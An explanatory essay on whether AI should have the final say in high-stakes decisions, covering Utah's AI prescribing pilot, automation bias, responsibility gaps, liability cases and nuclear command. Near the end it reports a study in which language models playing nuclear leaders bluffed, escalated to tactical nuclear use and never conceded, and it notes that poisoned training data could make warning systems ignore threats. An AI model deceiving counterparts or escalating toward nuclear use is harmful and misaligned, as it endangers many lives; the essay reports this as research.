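# Whether AI should have the final say in existential, medical, legal and educational decisions

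## What it means to give an AI the final say

Generative AI systems, chiefly large language models, produce text or other content in response to requests. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and officials now consult these systems, and older predictive software, when they make decisions about other people. Most of this use is decision support, in which the system informs a person who still makes the decision. An AI has final authority, or the final say, when its decision takes effect without anyone else's approval. People disagree about whether AI should ever have that authority over decisions that can end or reshape a life, such as launching a nuclear weapon, stopping a treatment, sentencing a defendant or failing a student.

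### One prescription in four stages

Since January 2026, patients in Utah who take medication for a chronic condition have been able to ask an AI system for a refill, in a pilot the state runs with Doctronic, a health-technology company. According to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026), the patient picks the drug from a list of earlier prescriptions and answers clinical questions. If the system finds a refill appropriate, it sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy.

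*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides a chain like this into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The prediction is an estimate that the patient can safely keep taking the drug. The recommendation is a proposal either to renew the prescription or to pass the case to a physician. The decision settles which of these will happen, and the execution is the transmission to the pharmacy. Each stage can fail in a different way. A prediction can be inaccurate. A recommendation can rest on improper grounds, such as the patient's sex when it is medically irrelevant. A decision can be a reflex rather than a judgement. An execution can exceed the system's permissions or be impossible to reverse.

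The division is the three authors' own synthesis, but it follows a well-known earlier scheme. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the work that a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may read and analyse a patient's whole record unaided and still leave the choice to a doctor. The earlier scheme treats proposing a decision and settling it as different degrees of automation within one category, but it helps to separate them when asking who has final authority.

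An AI has the final say when it makes the decision itself. Automating the prediction before a decision or the execution after it does not transfer that authority. For example, software that sends a prescription after a doctor has clicked "approve" is only carrying out an order. Utah's pilot gives the system this authority in its second phase. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) explained in a letter to the state's medical board that in phase one, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, while in phase two, a clinician reviews the renewal soon after the system has issued it. The patient could not tell the difference, because she answers the same questions and collects the same tablets in both phases.

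### From approval of each case to no review

Several arrangements fall between having a doctor approve every decision and having nobody check the machine. They differ in when a person reviews cases and how many they review.

| Arrangement | What a person does with renewals | Who settles the case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each one before it takes effect | The person | Approval becomes automatic under a heavy load |
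| Retrospective review | Checks each one after it has taken effect | The system | The harm may come before the check |
| Sampling | Checks a share of them afterwards | The system | Errors outside the sample go unseen |
| No review of cases | Watches totals at most | The system | Harm to individuals surfaces late |

Two other common labels describe people who don't approve individual cases. A person "on the loop" monitors a running system and intervenes in exceptional cases, while a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and looks at aggregate results.

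Reviewing a decision after it takes effect is more useful when someone can still undo the mistake. A physician who spots a bad prescription renewal the next morning can call the patient, but a review after the withdrawal of life support comes too late to save the patient.

Human approval in advance is a weaker safeguard than it looks because the people approving may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley described overreliance as a form of misuse that leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. They listed workload and the machine's reliability among the things that affect monitoring. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, mentioned in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous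 car drive straight into an object.

A long queue is enough to make people rubber-stamp an AI's output, approving it without real examination, even if they don't trust the AI. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer at a lending company who handles about three hundred of an AI agent's proposals a day. Over eight hours, that leaves about 96 seconds for each, including those that would freeze a borrower's account. The reviewer formally holds final authority but lacks meaningful human control, in which a person understands the decision, can change it, and can fairly be held responsible for it.

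### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and much of the argument about AI comes from people switching between these meanings. Suppose an AI system renews a prescription for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail, and the drug injures her.

- Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought the harm about: the system's output did, much as a faulty valve might.
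- Moral responsibility is a matter of deserved blame or praise: a manager who knew that the system ignored kidney tests, and released it anyway, deserves blame.
- Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to those affected and to bear the consequences if it was wrong: the medical director owes the patient an explanation and may lose the post.
- Liability is legal responsibility for harm: a court orders the company to pay her compensation.

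An insurer can pay out without anyone explaining what happened, and a company can owe damages although no one in it did anything blameworthy. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its system to a physician's standard. That helps with compensation, but it does not identify whom an injured patient should ask for reasons.

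Accountability matters most in what follows, and it is easiest to see in an ordinary case. The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023) describes a financial adviser who refuses someone a loan. The applicant can ask the adviser for reasons and, if they are poor, complain to a supervisor or a regulator. Both steps require someone who made the decision and can defend it.

When a machine is involved in a decision, there may be too many candidates for blame. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) describes a crash in April 2024, when a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist while the driver, who was supposed to be supervising, looked at a phone. Police arrested the driver, but Bonderud points out that one could also blame the company, the safety regulator or the people who wrote the software. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain harms leave a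 "responsibility gap", where no person can fairly be held responsible.

### Two senses of "existential"

Some decisions are existential because human survival may depend on them. Nuclear launch is the standard example, and the release of a very capable AI system may be another. Others are existential for one person because they concern how that person lives or dies. Ng Kwan Hoong, an emeritus professor of biomedical imaging, gives an example in The Star's *AI can recommend; humans must decide*. An AI system compares an unconscious patient in intensive care with thousands of similar cases, estimates that the chance of recovery is extremely low, and recommends withdrawing life support.

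The two senses call for different kinds of evidence. Hospitals make decisions about life support often enough to keep records, compare outcomes and estimate an error rate, so a claim that a machine decides better than people can rest on data. No such record exists for decisions to start a nuclear war. The same claim about a launch decision has to rest on simulations and on reasoning about how the machine would behave in a situation that has never occurred. Sampling decisions and reviewing them afterwards may be tolerable for prescriptions, but it is no use for a nuclear launch.

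### The two positions

The tool position holds that AI may research, cross-check human judgements and generate alternatives, but that a person decides and answers for the decision. In Ng's example, the doctors may accept that the machine's estimate is statistically sound, but the question remains of who is prepared to accept the consequences. *The Illusion of Friendship* (Islam, 2026), which argues against emotional attachment to chatbots, gives a more philosophical basis for the position. It argues that generative AI is not a moral agent because it lacks consciousness, intention and accountability, so people remain responsible for interpretation and action.

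Supporters of the tool position tend to conflate two arguments, one about competence and one about answerability. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made the first when it objected to the prescribing pilot, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment to adjust doses and catch side effects and new drug interactions. This is a serious objection, but a system that did all of this reliably would meet it. Ng's argument from answerability would still hold if the machine never made a mistake. Only an argument of this second kind can support a non-delegable decision, one that a law, a professional rule or a moral argument reserves for a person however capable the machine is.

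The phrase "generate alternatives" is also a weakness in the tool position. A system that chooses which three treatments a doctor considers has already made part of the decision, even if the doctor picks freely among them.

The opposing position is that where a machine decides better, insisting on a human decision leads to avoidable deaths or injustice. If a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer prevents 50 mistakes. Review then does more good than harm as long as the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than 50 of the 900 correct outputs. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 10 cases, the same reviewer prevents 5 mistakes and must wrongly overturn fewer than 5 of the 990 correct outputs. These figures are invented and treat all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are, but in general, the better the machine, the better its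 reviewer must be at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Review can also cause harm through delay, since a patient who waits for a doctor's approval may run out of medicine.

Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, disputes the tool position's view of accountability. He argues that punishment is a clumsy way to improve people's behaviour, and that we have better ways to improve machines, because we can record everything they do, withdraw them at once and reprogram them. His example is Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, one of whose cars killed a cat in San Francisco. By his rough estimate, human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many drive off before anyone reads the number plate.

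I think this is right about prevention and incomplete about accountability.

Retraining a car does not give the cat's owner an explanation. A comment beneath the post adds that a human driver's account of an accident draws on thinking that really took place, whereas an AI's account may be a plausible story unconnected to its computation. Much of the pressure that Masley describes also falls on the company, which means on people. The disagreement is about what accountability is for. Machines may provide it well if its only purpose is to reduce future harm, but they do not if the injured are also owed reasons from someone who could have chosen otherwise.

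### The line from 1979

The tool position's slogan comes from a photographed page, which its owner attributed to internal IBM training in 1979. It says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". This conclusion assumes that whoever makes a decision must also be accountable for it. A critic can reject that assumption and say that the person who handed the decision to the computer is accountable.

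The origin of the page is poorly documented. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the photograph to a Twitter post from February 2017. The person who posted it later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing wrote to the IBM Corporate Archives about the page, and an archivist searched several times but found nothing. Branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website now prints the line above Bonderud's article and credits it to a training manual, without giving a source.

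Some evidence suggests the page is genuine. Contributors to Metabunk, a forum for checking doubtful claims, noted the punched holes in the paper and deciphered text showing through from another page, which lists the computer's accountability as "none whatsoever". They also suggested it may have been a workshop handout rather than a manual. By contrast, Morris (2025), in *Motto Origin*, found another IBM motto, "Machines should work. People should think", in print from about 1967. The 1979 line rests on one photograph and its owner's word, so it is best treated as a probably authentic fragment, not as a statement of IBM policy.

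### What accuracy leaves open

When software made obvious mistakes, both sides could argue only about accuracy, but that is harder now. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9 per cent.

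Multiplying the published percentages shows that if nobody had checked first, between six and seven of every hundred requests would have gone to a pharmacy without information that a doctor wanted. It is hard to judge whether that is a lot without knowing how often one doctor would question another's renewals, and the published figures don't include that comparison. The doctors' agreement with the system is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they worked from information the system had gathered, and automation bias could have made them more likely to accept its decisions.

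Even perfect accuracy would not settle the whole dispute. In commentary covered by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The pilot began because Utah officials waived those requirements, not because a system had passed a legal test of accuracy, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

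## Does handing over a judgement hand over responsibility?

Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions before anyone had made clear who would answer to a patient harmed by a bad renewal. Supporters of the tool position think there is a general answer, because people can pass on a task without passing on their responsibility for it. Their argument goes like this:

1. Choosing to rely on a machine is itself a decision, which a person or an organisation makes.
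2. The machine cannot answer for what it does.
3. So whoever chose, deployed or accepted the machine's judgement still answers for it.

Here, answering for a judgement means being accountable for it. The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises, because someone could accept both and still say that nobody is accountable. The argument also depends on the assumption that somebody must be, and much of the philosophical dispute is about that assumption.

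### Is relying on a machine a decision?

*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 885 product managers at Microsoft and interviews with 15 of them. It distinguishes the decision to delegate a task to generative AI from the later use of the tool. When deciding whether to delegate, managers considered how far they would be responsible for the outcome, whether the task was part of their professional role, and what their colleagues would think.

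These managers could choose which tasks to hand over, but many people can't. When a hospital builds a risk score into its only admission form, its management has chosen to rely on the score, but the nurse who fills in the form has not. So the first premise holds, but the person it makes responsible is often not the one using the system.

Several people can be responsible for the same decision. In Utah, officials waived the rules, a company built the system that renews prescriptions, physicians review its renewals, and a patient asks for one. Each of them chose something, but it would be odd to hold the patient as responsible for a bad renewal as the company. How responsible each person is should depend on what they understood and what they could have changed.

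With generative AI, users can easily overlook their decision to rely on a machine. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that these systems invite users to experience their output as if an agent had produced it, even when the users don't believe that. Asking a chatbot can then feel like consulting a colleague. But on the second premise, a chatbot cannot share responsibility for the results of careless advice the way a colleague does.

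### Can the machine answer instead?

A chatbot can produce an explanation and an apology on request, but it is much less clear whether it can bear consequences. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) argues that we can hold a machine morally responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. An army could damage or restrain a robot, but the relatives of the robot's victims would have little reason to see this as punishment. If a robot could suffer in the relevant way, it would be a moral person, and its army would have to care about its destruction as it does about a soldier's death. That would defeat a main purpose of sending machines to war.

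Retraining a system after it causes harm is not the same as holding it responsible. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) compares it to retraining a dangerous dog. The retraining may well work, but blame is addressed to someone who can recognise a moral reason and acknowledge having ignored it.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports a proposal by Christian List to treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, and give them a form of moral and legal responsibility. We hold companies to account even though they can't feel pain. However, a company has assets from which a court can take damages and directors whom it can question, while an AI system has neither unless the law provides them.

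Part of the disagreement is about what "responsibility" means. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that some writers use the word to mean deserving punishment, while others mean an obligation to explain and justify conduct. A future system might be able to explain its conduct without deserving punishment.

Even if a machine could be held responsible for its decisions, the people who put it to work would still bear responsibility. If a hospital hires a surgeon it knows to be incompetent, the surgeon is responsible for the operation and the hospital is responsible for the hiring. Sparrow denies that responsibility can be shared in this way, because he thinks nobody else can be responsible for what a fully autonomous agent does. The hospital seems to be a counterexample, at least if we count the hiring as something it can be responsible for. The tool position therefore depends less on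 the second premise than it appears to.

### When nobody could have predicted the output

The main challenge is that blame may be unfair when nobody could predict or control what the machine did. Matthias set out this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

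A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement, since no manual can list what it will do. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift had changed its settings in response to traffic in the building. Such systems learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one. Matthias says that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap.

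He also considers software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. If the software tells a healthy patient that he has cancer, the designers can say they made the safer choice and disclosed the limitation. Having a pathologist confirm every diagnosis would solve the problem, but the designers built the system for places that have no pathologist.

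In Sparrow's more extreme example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons that would not excuse a human pilot. Its programmers may have warned the army about its limits, and the more it learns from experience, the less its choices reflect their work. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as he would by firing artillery that might land off target. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, punishing him means punishing him for something he didn't control. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve blame.

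Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because nobody could take responsibility for the deaths they cause. He thinks a just war requires that someone can take responsibility for each death, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His argument therefore counts against the claim that someone is always responsible, but it supports leaving such decisions to people. Matthias, by contrast, considers giving up learning machines unrealistic, which leaves society facing the responsibility gap.

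Both arguments are about responsibility for a particular output. Deploying the machine is a separate decision, and people can often predict enough to answer for it. Suppose tests show that a hypothetical prescribing system makes one harmful renewal in every 1,000, and a company uses it for 50,000 renewals. Nobody can predict which patients it will harm, but the company can expect about 50 harmful renewals, and the patients can ask why it thought that acceptable. Matthias allows for something like this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers. This is a large concession because it returns much of the responsibility to people.

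*The risks of autonomous machines* goes further and denies that responsibility gaps exist. It argues that some harms are nobody's fault, and that blame for the others falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. The important question, on this view, is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

This works best when someone has measured the risk. A general-purpose chatbot will receive requests that its developers never tested, and it may fail in ways they had no reason to expect. They can then be held responsible only for releasing a system with unknown failures. Sometimes that will have been reckless, but when it was reasonable, the injured person will have nobody to blame.

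### Owing an answer without being at fault

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that this leaves a gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, either we can trace the harm to a person, who is then responsible, or we can't, in which case we were wrong to demand that someone be held responsible. *Find the Gap* quotes Tigard's point that we often hold others to account to discourage repeated harm, and not necessarily because they deserve to suffer. We can still do this with the people who design and run a system, since they can understand moral reasons and change what they do.

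Tigard shows that nobody escapes blame they deserve, but the injured person may still have a complaint. A patient might accept that nobody was at fault and still want the company to explain why it used the system, to apologise and to help her.

Goetze explains why she can expect this. He gives the example of a child at a family dinner who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did nothing wrong, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility, and argues that computing professionals are similarly obliged to take responsibility for harm that their systems cause, even when they are not to blame.

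The comparison with parents is persuasive in showing that someone has an obligation, but less helpful in identifying who. A child has one or two parents, whereas an AI system may have hundreds of developers. Goetze assigns the obligation to computing professionals because of the special connection between their agency and the systems they create. But a programmer may have had no say in how a hospital used the software. In decisions about individual people, the organisation that chose to use the system is often a better candidate, because it can explain that choice and reverse it.

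In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose another option, in which a person of sufficiently high standing gives a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Victims' relatives would then know whom to hold responsible. But agreeing to take the blame probably doesn't make someone deserve it, and an organisation might be tempted to appoint someone it considers expendable.

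Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome the responsibility gap. Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone. If two patients need the last ventilator, the doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty whatever she does. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare her that guilt. This is plausible for some choices between equally strong claims, but a hospital could also call an ordinary shortage a tragedy and use the machine to avoid explaining why it had bought so few ventilators.

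### Control without approving every case

Sparrow pointed out in 2007 that having a person approve every output might not be enough to fix a lack of control. He describes research on displays for fighter pilots, in which AI interprets the radar data and shows each object as an icon marked friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but relies on the machine's label, and it is unclear how responsible the pilot is if the label is wrong.

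*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for control, neither of which mentions approval. The first, called tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If doctors would stop a drug when a patient's kidneys begin to fail, a prescribing system that tracks their reasons will stop renewing it when a test shows kidney failure. A system that keeps renewing the drug because the patient has always taken it does not meet the condition, even if it runs exactly as programmed.

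The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A hospital can fail this condition without anyone being careless, because the engineers who understand the model may not know how the wards use it, and the doctors who do know may not understand the model.

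Approving every case did not give the overloaded lending reviewer meaningful control, and it may not be necessary for control either. A system that acts without case-by-case approval might still be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right reasons and someone understands it well enough to answer for it. Supporters of the tool position therefore can't rely on meaningful human control alone to show that a person must settle each case.

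Tracking also doesn't specify whose reasons a system should respond to. A hospital manager may want shorter stays while a doctor wants to keep one patient another night, and a system can't respond fully to both.

### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a person in the process can make blame less fair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

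One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who suddenly had to fly the plane themselves, stalled it. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and accounts that focus on their errors can leave this out.

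Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung. Yeung expects people who supervise automated decisions to be reluctant to intervene, and warns that their main role may become "soaking up fault" for systems they only partly control.

The conclusion that whoever "accepted" the machine's judgement answers for it is dangerous if taken literally, because it places the burden on the last person to click a button, who may be the most junior person involved. A fairer version would count acceptance only when the person had the time, information and authority to refuse. Where those are missing, the people who designed the job should answer for the outcome.

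*Owning Decisions* distinguishes accountability from attributability. Whether an action is attributable to someone depends on whether it expresses something about them. A doctor who approves a recommendation she cannot assess may be formally accountable, but it is hard to attribute the decision to her.

### What the law does when a machine gets it wrong

Courts have to rule on responsibility before philosophers settle these questions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case from February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had to decide whether an airline was liable for its chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page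 that said they couldn't claim after travelling. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

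The case fits the three-step argument well. Air Canada chose to use the chatbot, nobody could usefully sue the chatbot, and so the airline answered for it. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and caused a loss when the customer reasonably relied on it. The tribunal did not hold that a company must pay for every mistake its software makes, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been generative AI. Courts similarly require lawyers to check what they file, even if a chatbot drafted it.

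In negligence law, someone who takes care in choosing an independent contractor is ordinarily not liable if the contractor is careless. But some relationships create a non-delegable duty, which means that whoever delegates the task remains liable if it is done carelessly. The leading English case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a ten-year-old girl who had suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a duty to ensure that those it hired took care, and that it could not escape this duty by outsourcing the lesson.

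Lord Sumption listed the features that typically create such a duty:

- The injured person is especially vulnerable or dependent, as a pupil or a patient is.
- An existing relationship places her in the defendant's care.
- She has no control over how the defendant carries out its obligations.
- The defendant has handed over a function that is part of its duty to protect her.
- The contractor was negligent in performing that function.

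A hospital patient whose treatment depends on AI would fit most of this list. The last item is difficult because software has no duty of care of its own, so it cannot be negligent in the way a swimming teacher can. The patient might have to prove that the supplier or the hospital's staff were careless, and she might fail if nobody could have foreseen the output. The responsibility gap would then reappear as a gap in liability. Legislators could close it with strict liability, which requires no fault and already applies in some places to damage by livestock. Goetze objects that this settles who pays but not what anyone owes morally.

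An institution with a non-delegable duty can still delegate decisions. The education authority was free to hire someone else to teach swimming. Similarly, a hospital could let an AI system choose treatments, while the hospital itself explained the choices to patients and paid for any harm. The principle that responsibility stays with people therefore does not rule out giving a machine the final say. Supporters of the tool position need a further argument to rule it out.

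### Would it matter if the machine were perfect?

Objections about error, like the one Utah's medical board made, weaken as a system improves. Some arguments that sound more fundamental are also about error.

DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, argues that important decisions combine facts with moral judgement, and that people learn to combine them by living with other people. An emergency doctor facing many casualties, for example, keeps revising both her assessment of the injuries and her sense of what matters. DeVita considers a proposal by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg to train AI on ethical rules and on surveys of what people find morally relevant, for instance in deciding who receives a kidney. He replies that even a deeply trained system would lack the moral knowledge that comes from social experience. This may be true, but it is a prediction about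 how well the system would decide, so DeVita would need another reason to object to a system that allocated kidneys as wisely as the best doctors.

Susienka argues that even if an AI system always reached the same sentence as an expert judge, the defendant would lose what she calls, following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, recognition respect. This is the respect that people are entitled to simply because they are moral agents. A judge shows it by bearing the moral weight of the sentence, which means endorsing it for this particular defendant while understanding what it will do to his life. An official who reads out a machine's result doesn't do this. Susienka thinks the same about a doctor's decisions and about a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment.

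She also sees a loss for the people who hand over the decision. Judges who apply a law to real defendants have to keep asking whether the punishment is right. If judges and other citizens stop making such judgements, she argues, they may stop feeling responsible for the society that makes the laws.

The argument from recognition is the best reason considered here for reserving some decisions for people, but a right to a human decision does not guarantee recognition. A judge who deals with forty defendants in a morning may bear very little moral weight for any of them. Susienka also objects that statistical predictions treat people as members of a group: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". But human doctors rely on survival rates too, and their patients would be worse off otherwise.

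It is harder to say what recognition is worth when the human makes more mistakes. Suppose human judges wrongly imprison 20 people in every 1,000 and a machine would wrongly imprison 10. Keeping the judges would then mean ten more wrongful imprisonments, and some defendants would surely choose the machine. Susienka doesn't say how to weigh recognition against these extra mistakes. She claims a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and leaves its boundaries to public debate. Her view also conflicts with Danaher's. He would sometimes lift the burden from the decision-maker, but she thinks bearing it is part of what the decision-maker owes the other person.

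Scott Robbins, a philosopher of technology, argues that people should not let machines make evaluative judgements, such as whether a traveller is suspicious or a job candidate is good. A biopsy can show whether software was right about a tumour, but no similar test can show that a candidate was good, because that depends on what we value, which may change. It is unclear what a perfect machine for evaluative judgements would be, or how anyone would recognise one.

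This doesn't show that people make evaluative judgements better, since we can't check theirs against an independent standard either. It also leaves out many serious decisions that are mostly factual, such as whether a scan shows a stroke. Factual and evaluative judgements are also often hard to separate. Predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again is a factual judgement, but using that prediction in sentencing requires an evaluative judgement about how much risk justifies prison.

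Joseph Weizenbaum made the broadest version of the case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He was an MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. According to Weizenbaum, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum objected that whether a computer can do a judge's work doesn't settle whether it should.

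Part of his argument does depend on the limits of machines. He wrote that because we had no way to make computers wise, we should not give them tasks that demand wisdom, and he warned against applications with irreversible effects that nobody could fully foresee. Better machines could weaken both objections, but they would not weaken his other claim, that it is wrong to substitute a computer for a person in work that involves respect, understanding and love between people.

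Weizenbaum asserts this more than he argues for it, and it doesn't specify which decisions are of that kind. Psychotherapy plausibly is, renewing a blood-pressure prescription probably isn't, and much of what judges, doctors and teachers do lies somewhere in between.

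## Nuclear launch decisions

Weizenbaum's warning about irreversible effects applies most obviously to nuclear weapons, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Public discussion tends to start with an algorithm that launches one by itself. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments find this scenario fairly easy to disavow, although they have not formally committed to renouncing it. It is harder to say how much a machine may shape the decision when a person still gives the order.

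### From the first warning to the order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of connected systems through which a state watches for attacks, plans, decides and passes orders to its nuclear forces. In the United States, a response to an incoming attack would go roughly like this:

1. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight.
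2. Officers at a warning centre assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading.
3. Senior commanders brief the president and set out prepared options.
4. The president, who alone has the authority, chooses an option or waits.
5. Crews check that the order is authentic and launch.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in less than half that time. The president might have only a few minutes to decide.

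AI could be used at any of the first three steps. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) lists analysing sensor data, identifying objects and threats, and evaluating courses of action as potential uses. It also reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, saw a use for AI in collecting and processing data and sharing it with allies faster.

Suppose a program labels a set of radar signals "missile, 97 per cent" when officers would have called them ambiguous. Another program estimates what the enemy intends, and a language model drafts three responses. The president still chooses among them, but without learning that officers would have doubted the signals. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that menus generated in this way may leave out creative, human-centred solutions, which might include a telephone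 call to the other side's leader.

It would also be hard to know how far to trust the "97 per cent". *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) explains that there is little data for training or testing AI in this setting, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in a real crisis. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, for example, and nobody might notice until a crisis.

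Even a very accurate system would raise mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. If a system observes 10,000 harmless events a year and mistakes only one in 100,000 for an attack, it will raise a false alarm about once a decade, and someone will have to disbelieve it.

### The false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the standard example of someone who did. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

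Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it up the chain of command, and he could not launch missiles himself. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. He also said he had been far from certain. No missiles arrived, and the usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

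Petrov's case shows that a person in the decision chain can catch a machine's critical error, but one case can't show how often people would. Nor does it show that Petrov prevented a war, since his superiors might also have doubted the warning. If the attack had been real, his doubt would have been a serious mistake.

A program could have reached Petrov's answer with a simple rule, such as "treat five missiles as a probable error and wait for radar", but somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand. Petrov also relied on his knowledge that the warning system was new and possibly unreliable. That reason for doubt weakens as warning systems improve. An officer whose system had made no mistakes in twenty years would have had much less reason to question it, and automation bias would have made him more likely to trust it.

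### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have to simulate a nuclear crisis to test how a machine would handle one. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models chose moves ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also signalled their intentions to the other side and could bluff by doing something else.

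In almost every game, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In about three-quarters of the games, the models threatened strategic nuclear attacks, which strike at the enemy's homeland, but they seldom carried them out. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give in. No model ever made concessions or withdrew, and the most any of them did was reduce the level of violence.

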